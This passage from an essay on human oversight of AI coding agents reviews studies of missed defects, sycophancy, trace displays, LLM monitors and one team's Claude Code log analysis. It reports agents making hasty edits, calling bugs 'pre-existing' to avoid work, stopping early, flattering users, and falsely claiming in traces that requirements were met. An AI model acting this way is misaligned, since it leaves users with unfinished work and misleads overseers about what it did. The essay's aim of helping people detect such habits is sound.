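If skill made no difference, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. But the percentages correspond to only 2, 18 and 8 defects, and one more success would have raised the beginners' rate to 25%. With groups this small, the tasks each group happened to get could also have helped or hurt its results, because some defects were much harder to find than others.

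The less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident. One participant knew what the code should produce but didn't fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. A beginner may therefore miss a defect without feeling much doubt about the code.

Knowing the subject should also help people notice patterns, because they can judge how much work a job needed. The billing developer knows that invoices and credit notes share a rounding function. When her agent changes that function without opening the credit-note code, she can tell it was too hasty. A new colleague would see the same one-file edit and have no reason to object. The developer can also better judge whether seven such edits in a day reflect a habit of the agent or seven simple jobs. This is an inference, since the experiment did not test it.

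Delegating the work may erode this knowledge. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge described how people lose the practice they need to step in when a machine fails, because the machine has taken over the routine work. After a year of accepting edits to code she no longer writes, the developer might find it harder to say which files an agent should have opened.

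### Success without noticing

Expert users also get better results from agents. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude read each transcript and rate the user's expertise on a five-point scale. Claude rated expertise in the task at hand, regardless of the person's job. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner.

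Novices' sessions met the strictest definition of success 15% of the time, about half the rate in sessions with intermediate or more expert users. The gap was wider in sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. Experts reached verified success in 15% of these sessions, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons account for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

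The study can't show that experts notice more of the agent's mistakes, because catching mistakes could raise a user's expertise rating. The signals Claude used to rate expertise included whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, and what the user asked it to verify.

Another problem is that a session can count as a verified success even if the person accepted code with a silent defect, because passing tests can count as evidence of success and such code passes them. This may explain why programming skill seemed to matter more in the laboratory than in Anthropic's data. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The gap could be that small even if people outside software accepted many more silent defects.

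Expertise may even keep an agent's habit from appearing. If the developer writes, "The rounding function is shared with credit notes, so check both," the agent will probably open both files. She'll get a good result, but she won't learn what the agent does when nobody tells it where to look. A less expert colleague who types "fix the rounding" is more likely to get the hasty edit, and has less chance of recognising it as hasty.

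Experts also have more to read, because their prompts produce about five times as much output as novices' prompts. Much of that difference comes from the kind of work they do. When Anthropic controlled for this and several other factors, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 13% more output, or about 63% more from novice to expert.

In the earlier model of noticing, a developer who read a fifth of the output and noticed half of the cases she read had a 1.4% chance of recognising an occasional habit. If each response became even 63% longer and she spent the same time reading, she would read about an eighth of the output. She would then have to notice 82% of the cases she read, instead of 50%, to keep that 1.4% chance.

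### Practice with agents

Dissanayake and colleagues found that experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects people resolved. Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI were also no more thorough than those who seldom did. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the idea that people learn to check agents well simply by using them.

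People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those at 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

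Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to stop it halfway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that these users may also have developed better instincts for when to step in.

That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user noticed a fault. Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of interruptions. In about 32%, users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context, and in 17% they stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their mind about the requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns, compared with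 just under 2% for beginners. Some of those interruptions must come from users who remembered something they had left out of the prompt.

Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on more complex tasks. The most experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged almost five a day.

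How often people interrupt an agent also depends on how well it works. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Those employees may have been paying just as much attention but had less to correct.

It is unclear whether this style of supervision helps people recognise patterns. Someone who watches the agent run can see the order of its steps, and so could notice a habit of editing before reading. But someone who has switched off approvals and turned to other work sees neither the steps nor the prompts. Experienced users have also seen far more turns than beginners, so they have had more chances to see the same behaviour twice. Anthropic counted interruptions, but its figures don't show whether a user keeps stopping the agent for the same reason,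 which would be better evidence that the user had noticed a habit.

The difference between new and experienced users has probably changed since the study, because many new users now start with the automated check instead of manual approval.

### Who complains when the AI gets it wrong

Complaints give a rough idea of which failures users notice. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the project share their conversations without their names. Claude Opus 4.6 found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. Potts and Sudhof call 79% of those failures invisible because the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

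A failure is "invisible" if the user gives no sign of it in the transcript. If a user recognises that an answer is wrong and closes the window, the failure still counts as invisible. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so the transcript could not contain a complaint about the reply. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%.

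The conversations are also old, dating from April 2023 to May 2024 and mainly involving GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof therefore gave 2,000 of the single questions to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is informative. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but no user read the new answers, so nobody could have complained about them and we can learn very little about users from this result.

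In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) compared users with different levels of skill at working with AI, but did not measure how well they knew the subject. They used about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, with models ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each user's fluency on a four-level scale. For most comparisons, they left out two large groups of unusual conversations.

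At least one failure occurred in 64% of conversations with the most fluent users, compared with 24% for the least fluent. The most fluent users attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5 compared with 1.5. Of their failures, 59% were visible and 22% invisible, compared with 12% visible and 86% invisible for the least fluent users.

Those percentages exaggerate the gap because the two groups had different numbers of failures. Invisible failures occurred in about 14% of all conversations with the most fluent users and 21% of those with the least fluent. The difference is still real, especially since the fluent users had harder tasks, but they also let many failures pass without comment.

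Some of the difference follows from how the study measured fluency. Claude gave high ratings to users who refined their requests and questioned the answers, and the strongest sign of low fluency was passive acceptance. A user who objects to a wrong answer therefore both makes the failure visible and looks more fluent. Potts and Sudhof found that fluency still predicted visible failures after they controlled for conversation length and task complexity, but those controls don't remove this overlap.

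The overlap may help explain why fluency mattered here when experience didn't matter in the laboratory. Dissanayake and colleagues asked how much people used agents, whereas Potts and Sudhof measured how critically people behaved in a conversation. Someone can use an agent every day for a year and accept nearly everything it produces. Fluency may help because fluent users question the output, a habit that people don't automatically develop with practice.

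Software development had the strongest association with visible failures among the ten most common subjects in the larger study. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can check the answers more easily and are inclined to challenge them. This is encouraging for the billing developer, but both studies looked at each conversation separately, so neither can show whether people who complained about a failure recognised it when it recurred in a later conversation.

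### Knowing how a model writes

Some people do learn a pattern from ordinary use. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired annotators to read 300 non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and the researchers disguised some of them by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human. Five of the annotators frequently used language models for their own writing. They had no special training or feedback, but their majority vote was wrong about only one article, and they did better than most of the automatic detectors in the study.

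A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters. If five readers make independent errors, each can be wrong about 7% of the articles and their majority will still be wrong about only one in 300. The developer reads alone, so 93% is a more cautious guide to what one such reader could do. If the five readers tend to make the same mistakes, each would have to be more than 93% accurate for their majority to do as well.

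The annotators explained each decision in a paragraph. They relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed more complex features that are hard to assess with automatic detectors. Their explanations go further than an impression that a text feels artificial, because someone who can name the words could count them. An OpenAI researcher did something similar by asking for a count of the word "goblin".

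The result doesn't prove that using language models taught these readers to recognise AI text, since people who write a lot may simply be better readers. But if exposure did teach them, the conditions for learning were good. In terms of the earlier model of noticing, AI wording occurs in nearly every response, and users nearly always read it because they need the text. They also have a lifetime of human writing to compare it with.

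A developer who reads only Claude's closing messages could become expert at recognising its prose without learning anything about how it searches her project, including whether it habitually reads too few files. To judge its searches, she would need to see the log and know how a careful programmer would have done the job.

Sometimes an agent's wording is a clue to its working habits. One user had learned to associate the phrase "pre-existing issue" with Claude avoiding work, and made a program interrupt Claude when it used the phrase. Such clues could be very useful to people who skim, because they can search for a phrase even when the habit itself is hard to see. The clues probably go out of date, since a new model can avoid work just as often but describe it in other words.

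### Testers who felt that something was off

An expert can also sense a pattern they can't name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

Before a release, experienced designers at OpenAI spent a lot of time talking to the new model in what they called "vibe checks". They knew the company's written standards for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and people at the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

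The other evidence looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, though none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A few ordinary users also tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against a vague unease and released the model. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

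OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and said the testers had been hinting at something important. They had noticed that the behaviour was odd but had not worked out which tendency connected the odd cases. The users' approval was misleading because people tend to like a model that agrees with them, as research on flattering chatbots has shown. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and believes this probably contributed to the problem.

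However, this story is easier to interpret in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how many testers were uneasy, or how often they had felt the same about earlier versions. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The testers' unease deserved a lot of weight if they had expressed it only about this update, but it was nearly useless as a warning if every update had felt slightly off to them. Nobody could tell which was true without a record of their earlier impressions.

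OpenAI said it would start blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement. A developer working alone can also act on a sense that something is off, by deciding exactly what seems odd and looking for it in the next few responses.

### What experts overlook

Expertise helps people find what they are looking for, but sometimes does little to help them notice anything else. In an experiment published by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in 2013, 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each radiologist read five scans of 100 to 500 images, with an average of ten nodules per scan. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla faded in and out over five images. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 of the 24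 radiologists did not report seeing it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means missing something obvious and unexpected while concentrating on another task. The radiologists were looking for bright nodules, almost the opposite of the dark gorilla they missed. An expert might be right to ignore a gorilla, since it is irrelevant to a diagnosis, but some of the experiments with radiologists covered in the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* used unexpected objects that mattered medically, such as a large breast mass. The review also notes that finding one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice others. Similarly, a developer who has just caught a wrong total in a diff may feel that she has done her checking, and pay less attention to how the agent arrived at that total.

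The comparison with an agent's habits is loose. The gorilla appeared once, in five images out of hundreds, while a developer has a new chance to notice a habit each time it recurs. But each instance of a habit is less conspicuous than a gorilla in a lung.

The experiment helps explain why the frequent AI users succeeded. Russell and colleagues told their annotators to decide whether a person or an AI had written each article, so they were looking for the pattern they already knew. The billing developer has no such instruction. She opens a diff to check whether the amounts are right, and her knowledge of invoices makes her good at that. The diff may also show that the agent has changed only one file, for the seventh time that day, and she can see this without wondering what the agent read first.

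## Changing what the reader is shown

A different display might prompt the billing developer to ask what her agent read before it edited a file. The research institute Data & Society (2026) argues that users can oversee agents only if builders deliberately design for this. Researchers have tested several designs, mostly with agents that use a web browser, but they measured how well people handled problems in single tasks, not whether anyone recognised a recurring pattern.

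### What people missed in a detailed trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a browser for its user. Its trace lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

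In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

Many of the errors began with a guess by the agent. In six aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, it listed three items as added to the cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed it.

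Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers saw many runs, so they could compare tasks and notice an inconsistency that a user with only one task could not. The agent consistently assumed that the family were not residents when using the aquarium's website, which requires visitors to tick a box to claim the residents' price. It consistently assumed that they were residents when using the website of a children's museum, which lists all its prices on one page. Either assumption is reasonable in its own task, so neither would look like a mistake to someone who saw only that task.

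### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a few sentences, with links to screenshots. The specification gave a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct, then listed the agent's assumptions, such as that the family would bring no guests to a museum.

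Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right one:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

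The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23, so each display is only three judgements better than the one above it. Each display also had its own tasks, so some displays may have had easier ones. The specification's advantage is therefore little more than a reason to test it further.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Giving people a better view of the process may therefore fail to expose an agent's working habits, and may make them more willing to accept the result because the steps look plausible. Readers would probably miss a habit of opening too few files, for example, since each step the agent did take would look fine.

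Participants liked seeing the assumptions because they showed choices the agent had made without asking. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. Both kinds of information could help readers notice when an agent habitually leaves something out. If the developer's agent listed "credit notes do not use this function" as an assumption, she could object.

### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

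The final interface combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new people judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread of the scores:

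$$g = J \times \frac{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

$M$ is the average for each interface, $s$ is the standard deviation and $J$ is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when people missed an error, they rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average with the old interface and 4.82 with the new one. The difference is 1.18, the standard deviation is about 1.35 and $J$ is about 0.96, which gives an effect size of 0.85 after allowing for rounding.

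| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the new interface could help or harm. The interval for the 41 seconds saved in finding errors also includes zero. Only the interval for how confident people were after missing an error narrowly excludes zero. It is one of nine intervals in the study, and if the interface had no effect, nine independent intervals would have a 37% chance of including at least one that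 excludes zero. The scores also come from 22 judgements by at most 12 people, so some people probably counted more than once.

The published averages imply that people found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old interface.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. They made the checklists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so they ticked requirements that the agent wrongly claimed in its trace to have met. The ticks could therefore look like independent checks when they only repeated the agent's claims. However, participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, and many did, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that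 effort in everyday life.

### Choosing the decisions to show

A practical version of the specification would need software to pick out the important choices. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as monitors for this purpose. The method first sorts the agent's work into groups of evidence. For a session, each group links a request to the agent's actions and response. A monitor then reads these groups and identifies decisions that the user should check.

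In one task, the monitor received a real programming session that stopped just before the user objected to something, and had to identify the decision that prompted the objection. In another, it had to find five changes to a program that broke the documented requirements but passed the existing tests, such as giving credit for a similar answer when only an exact match should count. Grouping the evidence improved most scores across eight models, but no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures for real sessions.

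These scores measure the models, and Sun and colleagues give only five case studies of how the method could help people. The real sessions also come from moments when a user complained, so a monitor that does well on them has learned to find what users already notice. It might never flag an agent's habit of skimping on research if users don't complain about it.

### Preventing problems and correcting them

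Showing finished work differently is only one way to support oversight. The 17 experienced developers Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and watched it run.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 people on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent, and in how closely the person stayed involved. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they could correct the ones they saw. With plan-based strategies, agents took fewer problematic actions, but people didn't become correspondingly better at stopping the rest. Participants didn't rate any one strategy best on every measure.

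Prevention may therefore be easier than correction, which would fit with Claude Code users rejecting plans far more often than permission prompts. According to Chen and colleagues, whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like it needed their judgement, so having a stop button wasn't enough.

Planning may also make an agent's habits harder to recognise. If the developer writes "open the credit-note code first" into every plan, she prevents the hasty edit but loses the chance to see it recur. This is usually worthwhile, but she may be surprised when she gives the same agent a job without a plan.

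### Four reading practices

A reader can also change her own routine without waiting for a new interface. Four practices address different reasons why people miss habits, and the evidence for most of them comes from outside AI:

| Practice | Problem it addresses | Evidence with AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a random sample in full | She never opens the parts that show the habit | None so far; borrowed from medical laboratories |
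| Reading several responses side by side | She judges each result on its own | Indirect, from a comparison of chatbot answers |
| Keeping a written list of habits | A single case looks normal | Only for lists of one task's requirements |
| Planting test cases | She expects nothing to be wrong and stops looking | Used to measure people's checking; borrowed from airports as a remedy |

Suppose that each day the developer picks one of her nine jobs at random and reads the whole response, including the trace. In four weeks she reads 20 responses, which takes a little over three hours at ten minutes each, compared with 30 hours for all 180. If a habit appears in 30% of responses and she notices it in half of the cases she reads, she has about a 60% chance of noticing it at least three times. For a habit that appears in 5% of responses, that chance is only about 1%. If she spends the same three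 hours reading only closing messages, she has almost no chance of noticing a habit that shows only in the trace.

The reader should choose at random which job to read, because a habit can occur in work that looks good. If she reads only the jobs that seem suspicious, she'll learn how the agent behaves when something has gone wrong.

Medical laboratories have compared reading a sample in full with reading everything quickly. According to *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, experts recommended a quick second look at every slide over a second reading of 10% of the negative slides at normal speed. The quick look, which took 60 seconds, was as good at preventing missed cases. This makes sense for finding a single mistake, because rereading a sample can't catch an abnormal slide in the other 90%.

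But laboratories also use second readings to judge the person who read the slide first. *Informatics applied to cytology* explains that they can compare the two readings to see where a particular technician tends to miss abnormalities. A developer looking for an agent's habits has a similar aim, and she doesn't need to read every response to find them. The analogy makes skimming seem somewhat more thorough than it is, since a technician's quick look covers the whole slide, while a developer who skims may never reach the trace.

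**Side-by-side reading.** In Bo and colleagues' study, an annotator who compared the two chatbots' answers directly identified the agreeable one more easily than the students did, but the annotator also knew what to look for. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study asked for a display that would compare several options automatically, but the researchers didn't build one.

Seeing cases together may not be enough, since most people who saw the skewed training pictures didn't notice the bias. Lining up the same part of each response probably helps. If the developer copies the first sentence of the agent's last ten self-reports into a column, repeated praise will be hard to miss. To spot working habits, she could line up what the agent did before its first edit in each job. She still needs to know whether the jobs were similar.

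A reader with a written list knows what to treat as odd before she has seen it several times. But knowing about sycophancy in general hardly seemed to help the students in Bo and colleagues' study, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist made people more confident without helping them find more errors.

The wording of the list probably matters a lot. It's easy to answer yes to "Was the agent thorough?" without checking, whereas a reader has to look to answer "Which files did it open before the first edit?" Dissanayake and colleagues similarly conclude from their hidden defects that users need help recognising when the evidence in front of them can't support their conclusion. A list should therefore name the evidence as well as the habit. She should also write down the cases where the habit didn't appear, or she will be more likely to see it everywhere. A list covers only known habits,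 so she still needs to read some responses without one.

**Planted cases.** Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, so many airports project pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system tells screeners straight away when they have found a planted one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require this, but warn that the pictures sometimes look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

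The best recent evidence comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), in which Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked students to find a rare T or O among similar letters. In some blocks of trials, they added displays that always contained a target and pointed it out after each answer. In an experiment with 32 students, this raised detection of targets in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

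The benefit was specific to what the researchers planted. In an earlier experiment with 160 students, those who saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays got no better at finding the other. Eye-tracking may explain this, as it showed that students didn't inspect more of the display but looked first at items that resembled the letter they had often seen planted.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and these bursts also produced more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people read each image. Planting cases can still be useful, since a second reader is a demanding and expensive comparison,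 but a team that already has two careful reviewers may gain little from it.

Researchers studying agents have planted cases mainly to measure whether people catch them, as Anthropic did when it put a dangerous command into testers' permission prompts. A company could train people the same way by telling each person afterwards whether they caught the command. But if the results with letters also apply to agents, practice with dangerous commands won't help people notice that an agent reads too little.

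Planting a habit would be harder than planting a command, because a habit has to appear in a series of responses. A team could instruct an agent to skip background reading in a third of its jobs for two weeks, on work that is easy to undo, and see whether anyone noticed. If nobody did, the team would learn that a lack of complaints is little evidence that the agent has no other habits.

### Whether people should still read everything

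All these practices assume that people won't read everything. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) argues that they don't need to. Two years earlier he had advised developers to review every line of AI-generated code. He now thinks every change needs some review and a person who takes responsibility for it, but that reading every line is only one way to provide this and not always the best. He thinks how much a team can leave unread depends on how hard it is to check the work by other means and to undo failures that those checks miss. He says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a tool that writes code.

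One of his reasons is the volume of code. He reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and nobody can read that much more with care. Another is that automated review has improved. Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of their automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, and the share of proposed changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

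Osmani takes the last figure as a sign of how much careful human readers miss. But the analysis included only bugs that had reached users, not those that human reviewers had stopped. It can therefore show that automated review adds something, but not that it can replace the human reader. The 1% figure has a similar limit because it counts false alarms, not missed bugs.

One reply to his argument concerns the agent's habits more than bugs. Tests and automated reviewers check for problems that someone thought to specify. A person who reads the code can also notice that the agent has written its own date function for the fourth time this month, although the project already has one. All four versions work, so no test fails. If nobody reads the code, the duplicates accumulate unnoticed.

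Osmani's own post contains some of the best evidence for this reply. He cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 code review comments and found that only 14% were about defects. The rest included suggestions for better approaches, shared context and reminders of the team's norms. He concludes that handing review to machines is a weaker answer than it sounds. Much of what the human reviewers contributed depended on knowing how the team usually worked, and a person needs the same knowledge to see that an agent keeps departing from the team's usual practice.

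The reply is weaker as a defence of reading every line, because many of an agent's working habits don't show in the diff. A developer could read every changed line for a year without learning that her agent edits code before reading it. People who read that much code also tire and skim, so in practice they are choosing between ways of reading part of the work.

Osmani seems to be right that risk should decide which changes the developer reads closely for mistakes. She should read a change to the tax calculation closely and can leave a new button colour to the tests. But risk is a poor way to choose what to read when she is looking for the agent's habits, because she would see only its riskiest jobs, where her instructions are probably most detailed. She should spend some of her reading time on ordinary jobs picked at random, and read the trace as well as the diff.

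## Counting an agent's behaviour in one's own logs

The billing developer may suspect a habit after reading ordinary jobs in full, but she can't tell from twenty traces whether it has become more common since last month. To find out, she has to count how often it appears in her logs. Claude Code saves a log of each session on the user's computer, in a folder named in Anthropic's documentation, and a short script can search months of these files in minutes. Two engineers did this in early 2026, and their results started a public dispute about whether Claude had got worse.

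### The logs of 6,852 sessions

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, filed a public complaint that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). She and Ben Vanik work on IREE, an open-source compiler for AI models, and had been running more than 50 agent sessions at once. Vanik published their evidence as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The evidence covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April.

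The main measure is reads per edit, the number of times the agent opened a file divided by the number of times it changed one. Another measure is how often the agent edited a file it hadn't recently read.

| Period | Reads per edit | Reads, share of tool calls | Edits, share of tool calls | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 46.5% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
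| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 37.7% | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 31.0% | 15.4% | 33.7% |

Reads per edit fell by 70%, partly because the agent made more edits. As a share of all tool calls, reads fell by a third while edits more than doubled. If edits had kept their original share, the ratio would have fallen to 4.4 instead of 2.0. The last column, the share of edits made to unread files, is more convincing because it doesn't rise just because a team does more editing.

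Vanik also wrote a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent is about to end its turn. It searched the agent's message for phrases such as "pre-existing", "known limitation" and "should I continue", and sent the agent an instruction to keep working if it found one. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and Vanik says it had never fired before then. Of the hits the analysis sorts by type, 73 were for denying responsibility for a fault, 40 for asking permission to go on and only 18 for stopping too early, with phrases such as "good stopping point".

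Someone watching a single session would have had no reason to notice the change in reading, because how much an agent needs to read depends on the job. At the rates in the table, an average log of 34 tool calls would contain about 16 reads and 2 edits in early February, and about 11 reads and 5 edits in March. The phrases are just as hard to judge one at a time, since an agent that calls a bug pre-existing is sometimes right.

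There is also no normal number of reads per edit to compare a session with. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* counts 644 reads and 990 edits in another project, or 0.65 reads per edit, which is a third of the figure that Laurenzo and Vanik regarded as a collapse. Laurenzo and Vanik could recognise the change only by comparing their logs with their earlier ones.

### Did hiding the reasoning reduce it?

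Laurenzo and Vanik blamed a cut in the model's reasoning. Claude Code began hiding this reasoning in early March and hid all of it by 12 March. According to the analysis, this timing "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" and didn't reduce the amount of reasoning. He added that when Claude analyses transcripts with no visible reasoning, it may not detect that any took place.

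The team's own figures support him on this point. Each block of reasoning comes with a signature, a string of characters whose length closely follows that of the reasoning, so Vanik could estimate how much the model had reasoned even after the text disappeared. The median estimate was about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once Claude Code hid all the reasoning. The reasoning became much shorter before Claude Code hid it and didn't get any shorter afterwards.

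Cherny didn't deny the earlier fall and named two changes that could have contributed. From 9 February, the newly released Opus 4.6 used what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, in which the model sets how long it reasons. On 3 March, the default effort setting dropped from high to medium. The second change came too late to explain a fall in February, and according to VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo said that changing the effort setting hadn't fixed the problem in her team's tests.

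Cherny then read five sessions from another user, who had set effort to high throughout. He found that the agent had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented details, such as a list of software packages, but had reasoned at length in the turns it got right. He suggested switching off adaptive thinking while Anthropic investigated. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results, though another user said it helped a great deal.

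### What the postmortem confirmed

When someone asked Cherny whether he knew of any other internal change that could explain the decline, he said there was none, VibeCodeHQ reports. But a bug had been running since 26 March. It appears in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem published on 23 April, which blames three changes for the complaints:

| Change | In effect | Overlap with the team's logs |
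|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Last four weeks |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Last week |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | None |

The postmortem confirms that users, including those who found Claude forgetful, had good reason to complain. Anthropic called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

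The postmortem doesn't confirm the team's explanation or account for most of what they measured. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the first full week of February to 5.2 in the second and 2.8 in the third, two weeks before the earliest of the three changes. Adaptive thinking arrived at about the time of the drop, but the postmortem mentions neither it nor reads per edit. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied that it had lowered the level of reasoning because it was short of computing power. One customer's logs couldn't show whether that denial was true.

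One blogger who had followed the affair concluded in *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) that the measurements had held up better than the explanations, including some of the blogger's own. This seems right about the tool calls, but the phrase counts have problems.

### What else had changed

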